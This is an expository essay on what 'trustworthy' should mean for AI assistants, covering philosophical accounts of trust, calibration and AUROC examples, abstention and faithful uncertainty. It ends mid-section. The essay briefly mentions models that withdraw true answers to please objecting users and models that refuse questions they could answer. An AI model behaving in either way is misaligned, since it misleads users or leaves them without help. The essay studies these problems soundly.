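# What "trustworthy" should mean for AI systems in high-stakes and sensitive uses

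## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People ask them about symptoms, lawsuits and private distress, and the companies that build them and the governments that regulate them say they should be "trustworthy". Philosophers and psychologists argued over that word long before anyone applied it to software, and most of the vocabulary used in the argument about AI comes from them.

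To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that the person or thing will perform in a certain way. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman feels a tightness in her chest at night and asks an AI assistant whether it can wait until morning. The assistant says it probably can, since her description fits a strained muscle. If she goes to bed because of that answer, she has relied on the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's view that relying on an event requires only planning around the supposition that it will happen. The woman can therefore rely on the assistant and still have considerable doubt about its answer.

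Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. She trusts the assistant if she is willing to leave the matter to it, knowing that she could come to harm. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party. The assistant is trustworthy if it deserves trust for the task, regardless of how she feels.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often do not match in practice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan et al., 2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for people who act on a system's output with little or no trust in it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens et al., 2026) cites a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their own judgements about equally far in response to either. How often people accept an AI's suggestions therefore does not measure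 their trust in it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith et al., 2025) criticises research on programming tools for treating acceptance as a measure of trust, and points out that many developers adopt these tools while doubting their accuracy. A system can also seem more or less trustworthy than it is, since people form impressions of competence and character from thin cues, as Everett and colleagues note.

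Trust is usually specific to a task. The standard schema is "A trusts B to do X", which Benk and colleagues illustrate with a patient who trusts a dentist to do a root canal but not heart surgery. Similarly, an AI assistant might deserve trust to explain what angina is but not to judge whether a particular patient has it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier prefers a slightly different schema, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. B can fail by exceeding that discretion. For example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly.

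Trust also involves vulnerability, because whoever trusts gives someone else the chance to do harm. Close checking removes that chance and much of the trust with it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) write in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that the more evidence a person has that the other party will perform, the less she needs to trust. The woman at home asked about the chest pain because she lacks a cardiologist's knowledge, which also means she mostly can't check the answer.

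### The further factor

Most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus something more, and of trustworthiness as reliability plus something more, but they disagree about what the extra element is. Their main evidence is how people react to failure. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours timed their days by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, an alarm clock that fails to wake someone for a flight has not let her down, but a friend who promised to wake her and forgot has.

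Some theorists hold "risk-assessment" views, on which trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, for whatever reason. Critics object that this erases the difference between trusting a friend and merely relying on a clock. That difference may matter little to someone who only wants to know whether her chest pain can wait.

Baier's own answer is that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may still rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, or on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards, even though they no longer trust anybody involved. To trust the shopkeeper, they would have to count on his not wanting them harmed. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) distinguishes trust from mere predictability with the example of a man who remembers a birthday by giving his bank a standing order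 for the same flowers every year. The recipient can count on the flowers, but Baier argues that trusting a person means letting him use judgement about what would do one good, and the standing order involves no judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects objections to the view that trust is reliance on someone's goodwill. Goodwill seems unnecessary, because people seem to trust strangers without assuming the strangers wish them well. Relying on goodwill also seems insufficient for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. The philosopher Karen Jones at first defended the account by broadening "goodwill" to include qualities such as conscientiousness, but she later gave this up because she thought the broadened term meant little more than "some positive motive".

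The political theorist Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. His 2002 book, in a passage reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, describes trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. This account suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain. But a wish to keep the relationship going protects only some of the other person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable and serves most of their interests, but he ignores one without their knowledge, and they would hardly call him trustworthy if they found out. Commerce has a milder version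 of this problem, since a firm that wants its customers back has a stronger reason to serve the interests whose neglect they would notice than to serve the rest.

Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, proposed an account of trust based on commitments rather than motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells an example in which a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. The second person relies on the first but has no complaint on a day when there is nothing to spare. If the two have been planning their shared lunches together, the colleague has arguably taken on a commitment, and the person who goes hungry can reasonably expect an apology. On this account, being trustworthy means behaving as one's commitments require, whatever the motive. The account also explains how one can distrust a careless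 person without supposing any ill will.

The commitment account also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck who trusted the naval rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty and he felt betrayed, so he had trusted them to act against a commitment. Knowing about a commitment may also be of little help in predicting what someone will do if the commitment is only implicit or the person doesn't want it.

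None of the three proposals has won general agreement. Hawley's seems the most usable for advice from professionals and companies, because an outsider can often find out what a company has committed to do but seldom what anyone there feels. Some philosophers conclude from accounts of this kind that trusting a machine is a category mistake, though one may still trust the people who made it. Manzini and colleagues also describe a third attitude that some philosophers call confidence. For example, a patient who knows nothing of a hospital doctor's motives may still expect proper care because the doctor is licensed and subject to the law.

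### Matching reliance to performance

Whatever the further factor is, trustworthiness also requires competence, including some grasp of the limits of that competence. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, counts "terribly nice" people who overestimate how much they know as untrustworthy, and suspects that this failing is much more common than deliberate dishonesty. She also describes people with the opposite vice, who hedge everything and never volunteer information for fear of getting something wrong. They can't be called untrustworthy, but they don't help anybody. Baier observes that when we ask a stranger for directions in a foreign city, we trust them either to direct us properly or to admit that they don't know.

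A separate literature on users' trust grew out of research on automation such as autopilots and industrial control. It usually starts from a 2004 model by Lee and See. As Baltes and colleagues summarise it, a person's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on the system beyond its abilities, and too little leads to disuse, where they pass up help it could have given. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is how closely trust follows the particular system and situation.

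Calibrated reliance extends the same idea from attitude to action. It means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance requires more than an accurate view of the system's average performance. Someone who knows that an assistant gets six questions in ten right still doesn't know whether to accept a particular answer. For that she needs a sign that varies from answer to answer, and the obvious candidate is the system's own stated confidence.

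It matters both whether stated confidence is calibrated and whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the two are easy to confuse. Confidence is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the share of right answers at each stated level matches that level. (Lee and See use "calibration" differently, for the match between a person's trust and a system's ability.) Suppose two assistants answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. The first puts "60% sure" beside every answer, while the second puts 100% beside the six right answers and 0% beside the four wrong ones. Both are calibrated, but a user of the first can only follow all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, or reject all ten and lose the six right ones. A user of the second can follow the six right answers and ignore the rest.

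The second assistant's confidence shows discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the first assistant's does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the first assistant, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. For the second, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1.0.

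Real systems tend to fall somewhere in between. Suppose a third assistant gives 80% confidence to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. It is also calibrated. Across the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 12, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. A fourth assistant gives 99% to its six right answers and 90% to its four wrong ones. Its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly but is badly calibrated, and anyone who took its figures at face value would follow all ten answers.

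| Assistant | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% on all | 60% on all | Yes | 0.5 |
| Second | 100% on all | 0% on all | Yes | 1.0 |
| Third | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | Yes | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 99% on all | 90% on all | No | 1.0 |

Ten questions can illustrate calibration, but testing it takes many more. A system with a 60% chance of getting each answer right would score exactly six out of ten only about a quarter of the time.

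Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. In the simplest version, the designer sets a confidence threshold, and the system withholds any answer that falls below it. With the threshold at 50%, the second assistant gives only its six right answers. The third gives five answers, four of them right, and withholds two right answers and three wrong ones. The first gives all ten, but none if the designer raises the threshold to 70%. Abstention can therefore silence a system with no discrimination, but it cannot separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Silence can also leave people without help they need. A message that the assistant cannot judge this and that she should ring the emergency line would help the woman with the chest pain much more than a bare refusal.

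### High-stakes and sensitive uses

Her question is a high-stakes use, meaning that an error can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, money or rights. So is asking for the deadline to file an appeal, where a wrong date may end the case. A use is sensitive if the user is vulnerable or discloses private matters, regardless of how much harm a factual error could do. A man who writes to an assistant at night about his dead wife may not ask for any facts, and calibration is then of very little help in judging whether a reply is good.

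High-stakes and sensitive uses often overlap, as when someone describes suicidal thoughts and asks about a medication, but they are worth distinguishing because people entrust different things in each. Baier writes that when she confides her troubles to a friend, she trusts the friend to listen with some sympathy, to keep the confidence, and usually not to deal with the source of the trouble without asking. She lets the friend know about her affairs but still manages them herself. The friend can fail her in any of these ways without getting any facts wrong.

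Giving dependable answers, and expressing doubt where it is warranted, may therefore be only part of what "trustworthy" should require. Manzini and colleagues, for instance, want both the assistant and its developer to be competent and aligned with the user's interests. Others would require less, or would require something that an inspector can verify. They are all trying to establish what must be true of an assistant before a person has good reason to rely on it in uses like these.

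## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

If trust requires goodwill or commitment as well as reliance, then an AI system seems unable to deserve trust, however well it performs. A number of philosophers draw this conclusion. They usually object to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted for its ethics guidelines in 2019. They mostly accept that AI should be accurate, fair and secure, but they think a machine with these qualities should be called "reliable", and that calling it "trustworthy" misleads people about what it is.

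### Motives and blame

The philosopher Mark Ryan set out the argument in a 2020 article, *In AI We Trust*. On affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, a trustworthy party acts out of goodwill, which AI cannot do because it has no emotions. On normative accounts, a trustworthy party must be answerable for what it does, and it makes no sense to hold a program responsible. On rational accounts, trust is only a well-founded expectation that the other party will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan argues that this is just reliance. He adds that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see it as a person and diverts responsibility from those who build and use it.

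Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes a similar case about medicine. A burglar called Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday and is relying on her to do so next week. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, is in more pain than usual and is relying on Dr Smith, his GP of fifteen years, to relieve it. Brendan trusts Dr Smith, but Stan doesn't trust Jane. Hatherley says this is partly because Brendan expects Dr Smith to act for his sake. Hardin similarly wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one that served his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Obligation matters too, because Brendan thinks Dr Smith *ought* to help him and could blame her if she didn't try, whereas Stan only predicts what Jane will do. If an AI system misses a disease and the patient dies, people may blame the designers, the supervising clinician or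 the hospital, but it would be misguided to blame the system. Hatherley concludes that we can no more trust an AI than we can trust the sun to rise.

Hatherley thinks this matters because doctors may have to defer to AI. If doctors used AI the way they use a stethoscope, patients' trust in them would stay mostly intact. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosing and choosing treatments, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it, and patients will in effect be relying on something they can't trust. Losing that trust would be bad in itself, and it could also do practical harm, since patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive matters and keep to a treatment.

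Hatherley's argument moves too quickly from deference to a loss of trust. A doctor who accepts a blood test over her own hunch still decides whether to order the test, whether the result makes sense for this patient, and what to do and say about it. On Baier's schema, that discretion is much of what the patient entrusts to her. Hatherley's worry seems stronger when no doctor is involved. If the woman with chest pain would otherwise have rung a nurse, she has replaced a person who owed her care with an assistant that can't owe her anything. The company behind the assistant may owe her something, but Hatherley sets trust in institutions aside.

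### Would a moral machine help?

These arguments depend on what AI lacks, so they would weaken if someone built a machine with genuine moral motives. A more ambitious argument holds that even such a machine wouldn't help the people who have to use it. This argument applies to systems trained on cases with known outcomes and then used to help a person make a serious decision.

One such system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare staff use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score out of 20, which estimates how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. If the score passes a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a call screener decides, taking the score into account along with other information. A wrong score could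 lead her to investigate a family for no reason or to leave a child in danger.

On this view, a reliable agent does a task well and would also have done it well in relevantly similar situations. In their study of how screeners work with the Allegheny tool, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) describe a failure of reliability in which the score could change, seemingly at random, when screeners reran the tool without any obvious change to the inputs. Trust requires more than reliability. Someone who trusts a data scientist expects her to do the right thing, such as checking that her sample represents the population, and to do it for the right reason, namely that a skewed sample would be unfair to people.

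The argument also claims that AI systems can't act for moral reasons. It draws on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a norm can guide behaviour in two ways. People can think about a norm as a norm and ask whether it is a good one. Other animals can't do that, but they can feel drawn to follow one, as two dogs do when they go through the ritual of meeting on neutral ground. A system that adjusts its parameters to comply with a rule does neither. It is more like a planet obeying the laws of physics than like a child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong. The argument doesn't need this step, which is its most disputable because it relies on claims about machine understanding and emotion that are far from settled.

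Suppose a perfectly moral person took the tool's place and gave a call a 15. The screener would still need to know whether 15 was the right score for this family, and she couldn't learn that from the scorer's good character. Good character wouldn't make the score more accurate either, since a person can care about children without knowing which facts predict neglect. An amoral agent who understood the statistics well would be more useful. Knowing the scorer's emotions wouldn't help much either. If the screener learned that the scorer had acted out of fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what had caused the fear. A list of the facts behind the score would help her, but a machine without morals can supply one.

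On this view, trust is useful mainly when there is no track record. If you let your partner cut your hair for the first time, you have no evidence that they can do it, but you know they will try to do it well because they care how you would feel about a bad haircut. Their good character substitutes for a record of good haircuts. An AI system that developers have tested on many past cases already has a record, so users don't need trust to make up for a missing one.

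On this view, people should call a system "trustworthy" only if they mean something more than "reliable". Suppose the developers of the Allegheny tool notice that its scores rise with the number of allegations, even when the allegations come from parents retaliating against each other in a custody battle. They correct this, and someone praises the system as morally accountable because it learns from its mistakes. That praise means only that the scores are now more accurate, so "more reliable" would be enough. Designers should aim for reliability and tell users how reliable the system is.

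This is a good argument about a tool with a single job. It leaves out one benefit of character, since a conscientious adviser helps people spot errors by volunteering her doubts. But she can only volunteer the doubts she is aware of, and a designer can make a system report its uncertainty without giving it a conscience. People's ability to spot a system's errors therefore depends largely on what it reports.

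### What a reliability score can show

Defenders of this view have suggested the F1 score as one measure, but a screener can't use it to decide which results to doubt. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag, and recall is the share of deserving cases that the system flagged.

Suppose testers run a tool on 1,000 past calls, 80 of which needed an investigation. The tool flags 100 calls, 60 of them correctly, and misses the other 20 that needed one. Precision is 60/100, or 0.6, recall is 60/80, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. F1 describes the tool's performance on the whole test set, so if it were shown to the screener, it would be the same for every call, like the "60% sure" that an undiscriminating assistant puts beside every answer. Since 60% of the flags and about 98% of the all-clears are right, F1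 also isn't the chance that a typical result is right.

The proposal's illustration needs a different kind of number, a confidence level that varies from case to case. A screener should treat a score of 18 differently if the tool reports 80% confidence in it than if it reports 20%. Some methods, such as the logistic regression that the Allegheny tool uses, do give a probability for every call. But if the score out of 20 is just this probability on a different scale, showing both adds no information. The screener would need an estimate of how far off the 18 might be, for example because the training data included few families like this one.

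Even that estimate could miss the most important errors. If a model has no data on custody battles and counts every extra allegation as evidence of danger, it will probably assign high confidence to its scores for the retaliatory calls that a screener has reason to doubt. Screeners can catch these calls because they consider the caller's motives, which the tool has no information about.

It is an empirical question whether AI assistants can give users confidence figures that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and whether people use those figures well.

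Scores are also limited because they come from tests, and the cases a system meets in use always differ somewhat from the test cases. The data may be out of date or represent some groups badly, or people may be trying to fool the system. Someone also has to choose which scores to publish, and that choice can be biased in ways that are hard to detect. Users who go by the published scores are therefore relying on the engineers or regulators who chose them, or on the courts and the market to expose a bad choice. They still need some trust, though it seems more natural to place it in people and institutions than in a machine.

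The problem is much worse for general-purpose assistants. The Allegheny tool does one thing, and developers can compare its scores with what later happened. People ask an AI assistant about chest pain, appeal deadlines and grief, and nobody has measured its performance on most of what they ask. An assistant's high mark in a medical exam gives some idea of its ability, but not of how likely it is to be right about a particular woman's chest pain. Avoiding untested systems when the stakes are high is sensible for a well-defined problem such as reading a scan, where a specialised system could be properly tested. But the stakes of an open-ended conversation may not be obvious in advance. Someone may start by asking how to sleep better and mention chest pain ten minutes later.

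The user of a general-purpose assistant is therefore in something like the position of the person having the haircut. She has to rely on the assistant in a situation where it has no track record, so it would help if it were generally disposed to take care. This undercuts the claim that a moral machine would be no help at all, but it doesn't show that designers should try to build one. Nobody knows how to, and users would also have to work out whether its morals were real. The user mainly needs the assistant to recognise when a question is beyond it and tell her so. Faithful uncertainty, meaning wording that matches the system's internal doubt about an answer, would partly meet that need without requiring the system to have morals.

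### Reliable but unsafe

In the arguments so far, AI can be reliable, and the question is what else trust requires. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that reliability isn't enough even for the kind of trust people place in objects. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, such as a customer's trust in her tax adviser, from object trust, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, and he denies that generative AI deserves either. Both claims are only about current generative AI as a source of information. He allows that some future kind of AI might deserve trust, though he doubts that agentic systems will, because developers build them on generative ones.

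Pritchard argues that interpersonal trust requires, at a minimum, an informant who tells you what she believes to be true. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but a pupil who gave up his own creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed if he learned what she believed. In Pritchard's view, generative AI can't meet the condition because it mimics human reasoning without understanding its own output and so, like a thermometer, has no beliefs to report. People who trust it as they would a person are showing what computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which human-sounding output leads people to believe that a program thinks.

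Pritchard requires safety for object trust, meaning that the object could not easily fail. A parachute might open 99% of the time and still have a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It would be statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Beliefs can have the same defect. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, since a few balls falling differently would have made her wrong. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

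Pritchard compares generative AI to the flawed parachute because it is usually right but also makes up facts and sources. He thinks these errors show that it is indifferent to truth, since it will usually withdraw a false claim as soon as someone challenges it. He concludes that someone who believes a claim merely because an AI system produced it does not know it, though people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they check its output.

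Pritchard acknowledges that the claim about belief has critics, but the argument from safety doesn't depend on that claim. His evidence of indifference is weaker than it looks, because training that rewards pleasing the user could lead a system to withdraw its answers, true or false, whenever a user objects.

Pritchard and those who call for reliable AI seem to disagree largely because they use the word "reliable" differently. He uses it to mean getting a high proportion of answers right. Under the definition in the child welfare argument, a reliable system must also succeed in relevantly similar situations, so a parachute that works but comes close to failing every time isn't reliable. Both sides want a system whose success doesn't depend on luck.

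A single verdict on the whole technology is harder to accept, because safety varies with the question. An assistant could hardly get the capital of France wrong, but it might easily give the wrong deadline for an appeal in a particular court. Pritchard could reply that a user who believes both answers just because the assistant gave them has the same poor basis for each. That seems right, but if the assistant consistently marked the answers it could easily have got wrong, the user would have a better basis for believing the unmarked ones.

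### The objection from anthropomorphism

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, share Ryan's worry that talk of "trustworthy" AI encourages people to treat it as human. They point out that people talk to their cars and grow attached to them, but even car enthusiasts don't generally treat them as human partners. People find it harder to separate attachment from treating something as human when a system speaks their language.

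None of these authors tests whether the word has this effect. Someone who confides in an assistant has probably never read an ethics guideline, and the assistant's fluent, first-person replies presumably do far more to make it seem human. Ryan's point about responsibility is stronger. If an assistant gives dangerous advice, calling the AI "untrustworthy" makes it sound as though the AI was at fault, which suits the company that released it. Saying that the company released an unreliable product correctly places the blame on the company.

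### Healthy distrust

The debate over reliability mostly concerns people who use an AI system and want to know when to believe it. Paaßen and colleagues are more interested in the people affected by decisions made with it. Suppose a health insurer uses a system to estimate people's risk of future illness, and raises their premiums or refuses them cover based on the estimate. Even if independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, a customer could have good reason to distrust it. The insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk, she can't see how it arrives at the figure, and she may think that no machine should make such a decision. Greater accuracy could even leave her worse off, since a system that correctly predicted her illness would cost her more than one that missed it.

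Paaßen and colleagues call her attitude healthy distrust. They define it as a wary stance, partly reasoned and partly emotional, towards the way an organisation uses an AI system, rather than towards the system alone. Someone can have it while trusting the same system in other respects. They also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take on through their own decisions, and danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the system, but its customers only face a danger, and on Luhmann's account it makes no sense to ask them for trust. The families in Allegheny County are in much the same position. They don't use the score, so telling the screener how reliable it is can help them only if she acts on that information.

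Distrust alone gives people little protection. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people need something else to trust before they can sensibly distrust a system. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can rely on her own medical experience, which a patient doesn't have. People may also be unable to act on their distrust, for instance when they must use the system to apply for welfare.

Suspicion can also be harmful. In the psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review, suspicious people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations where routine strategies fail, but suspicion also made people more likely to reject true information. If the assistant correctly tells the woman with chest pain to call an ambulance, she could die if she habitually distrusts it. Healthy distrust seems more useful as a reason to let people challenge an organisation's decisions than as advice to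 individual users, and Paaßen and colleagues think that institutions and regulators often need to step in.

### Trust in a climbing rope

The charge that trusting AI is a category mistake assumes that people can trust only agents. Nguyen disputes this in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and people with failing memories say that their memory has betrayed them. Nguyen takes such talk at face value and proposes that one form of trust, alongside those that involve goodwill or commitment, consists in not questioning. Someone who trusts a rope has a settled tendency to take for granted that it will hold, and tends to dismiss doubts about it. People can adopt this attitude after weighing the evidence very carefully, and strong enough evidence can still lead them to give it up. Nguyen doesn't claim that ropes are open to moral criticism.

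This attitude goes beyond reliance. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope completely but keeps worrying about it. After another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but could no longer take them for granted. Not questioning things saves attention, which is why an experienced climber can think about the climb instead of the rope. Something a person doesn't question also becomes part of how they think and act, so its failure feels like betrayal. The drawback is that they accept its errors without checking. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they are too quick to build new technology into their thinking, and warns that a service such as Google Search can change without its users knowing.

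If Nguyen is right, it makes sense to ask whether an AI system is worthy of trust, meaning that it deserves to go unquestioned on a given task. "Trustworthy" would then mean more than "reliable". A system that gets nine answers in ten right might be reliable enough to use with checking, but nobody should stop questioning it. A system would deserve to go unquestioned only if its errors were very rare or came with a warning, across all the cases its users bring to it, and if this stayed true as the developer updated it. Climbing ropes come close to this standard, because modern ropes don't break in normal conditions and climbers know to be wary of old ones. It is hard to see how anyone could give a similar assurance about an assistant that answers questions on every subject.

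Designers of systems for high-stakes use therefore have to decide whether to encourage the unquestioning attitude or interrupt it. People may slip into it even without encouragement. Nguyen describes a technique from the climbing coach Arno Ilgner in which climbers practise falling until they are bored and no longer worry about the rope. The technique makes sense because the rope will hold. Somebody who asks an assistant fifty easy questions and gets good answers goes through much the same training. But if the next question is about chest pain, those answers are poor evidence that the assistant will get it right.

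That is a reason to interrupt users sometimes, but not all the time. A warning under every answer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so users will presumably learn to ignore it. If they did heed it, they would lose the time and attention that the assistant was supposed to save. Interruptions should be rare enough for people to notice and should come where the system is likely to be wrong or where an error would do serious harm. A thoroughly tested dose calculator might do its one narrow task as dependably as a rope holds a climber. The designers of a system that dependable can reasonably invite users to stop checking it.

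The right design also depends on what users can do when they question an answer. An Allegheny screener can look into the family's circumstances and consider why the caller rang. The woman with chest pain has no similar way to check the answer, so a prompt to think critically about it would not help her. But she could follow advice to ring the emergency line without judging the answer.

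## The view that knowing its own limits matters more than knowing everything

An assistant can warn people where it is likely to be wrong only if it can recognize those cases itself. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that trust depends on this ability and that knowing more facts can't replace it. They compare the assistant to a doctor. Nobody expects her to know everything, but patients value her for telling them whether she is certain of a diagnosis or still testing a hypothesis.

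Suppose the woman with chest pain gets through to a doctor by phone. "You've strained a muscle" and "It's probably a muscle, but I can't rule out your heart from here" express the same best guess, but only the second gives her a reason to go to hospital. A doctor who always gave her best guess without mentioning her doubts could be right as often as her colleagues and still be more dangerous to consult. The proposal doesn't depend on the assistant's motives, so people who deny that a machine can have goodwill could accept it too.

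### More facts or better awareness

Yona and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce the number of false statements a model makes. Developers can expand its knowledge boundary by teaching it more facts, or improve its awareness of that boundary so that it better recognises which questions it can't answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 30. If it learned enough facts to get 80 right, it would still guess at the other 20 in the same tone as before. If its awareness improved instead, it would know no more facts but would be better at recognising the 30 questions it can't answer. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding the boundary, and they conjecture that awareness is inherently harder to improve.

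Their argument covers short factual questions with one clear answer, put to a model that can't look anything up. It doesn't cover long answers or contested claims. They are most interested in obscure subjects, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. The example of the doctor and chest pain is only an analogy, because they examine the behaviour in a much simpler setting.

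They offer several kinds of evidence for the conjecture. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect false statements from a model's internal activity, work poorly on new material. Models sometimes make false statements with high internal confidence. Training that taught models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking didn't teach them to confess to factual errors. Some studies found that models made more factual errors, and abstained less well, when they reasoned at length before answering. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the models that made fewer errors did so largely by refusing more questions, including some they would have answered correctly.

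AI systems may still become more aware of their own limits. Developers have had little reason to train for this, since most tests reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Some researchers also think that models represent truth internally and that better probes will eventually find it. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes a single representation of truth that covers every obscure fact. They doubt that one exists because the confidence signals measured so far separate right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly, though they think the search is worth continuing. Their doubt seems reasonable, but the evidence covers only the methods people have tried, and a better method might find a stronger signal. Assistants could then use that signal to decide when to warn people, which would make the warnings more useful.

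### The cost of staying silent

An assistant that could perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones could withhold only the wrong ones. If it can't tell them apart perfectly, it has to withhold some right answers too. Yona and colleagues call this loss the utility tax and estimated it with a simulation.

Yona and colleagues generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a good deal, as they had in an earlier study of real models. The researchers adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come from the overlap. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.71. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step, withheld every answer below it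 and counted the answers that remained.

Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the right answers would still be discarded, and that share falls below 5% only once the AUROC reaches 0.95. The AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collect from other studies are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

At the 5% error target, about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong, because the error rate defined in the paper's appendix divides wrong answers by all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. At the 5% target, it withholds 39 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so the user sees 41 answers, of which 5 are wrong.

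| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | over 71 | under 4 | 5 | under 7% |

A user would presumably care more about the last column. With the score distributions in the appendix, limiting errors to 5% of the answers *given* would require the model to withhold about 97% of its right answers. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves at the very top of the confidence scale, where a simulation is least informative. But it does show that the 52% figure applies only to the easier target.

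Training a real model to abstain has a similar drawback. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model of the time, by asking it each trivia question ten times. They counted a question as known only if the model got it right every time. They then trained the model on examples that paired the known questions with answers and the rest with a reply amounting to "I don't know". After training, the model refused most of the questions it didn't know, but it also refused some that it did. Training it on pairs of better and worse replies reduced these needless refusals.

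At best, the model answered a known question or refused an unknown one on about 79% of the test questions. This probably understates how many correct answers the model withheld by refusing, because a question it would get right nine times in ten counted as unknown, and refusing it counted as a success.

Yona and colleagues say that companies are often unwilling to give up so many right answers, so they release models that answer nearly everything and are sometimes confidently wrong.

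### Hedging in proportion to doubt

Faithful uncertainty is meant as a third option besides answering plainly and staying silent. The assistant answers but expresses as much doubt as it has about that particular answer. Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so they treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as only a hypothesis for the user to consider. Redefining the word doesn't reduce the number of errors, so the proposal has to be judged by whether the hedges help people.

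The definition compares intrinsic confidence with decisiveness. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the one the assistant gave. Suppose someone asks for the deadline to appeal, and the assistant says 28 days. If testers ask ten more times and three of the answers contradict this, its intrinsic confidence is 0.7. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim was to be true, judging by the wording alone. Researchers use another language model to estimate this. "The deadline is 28 days" might get 0.95, and "I think it's 28 days, but confirm that with the court" might get 0.7.

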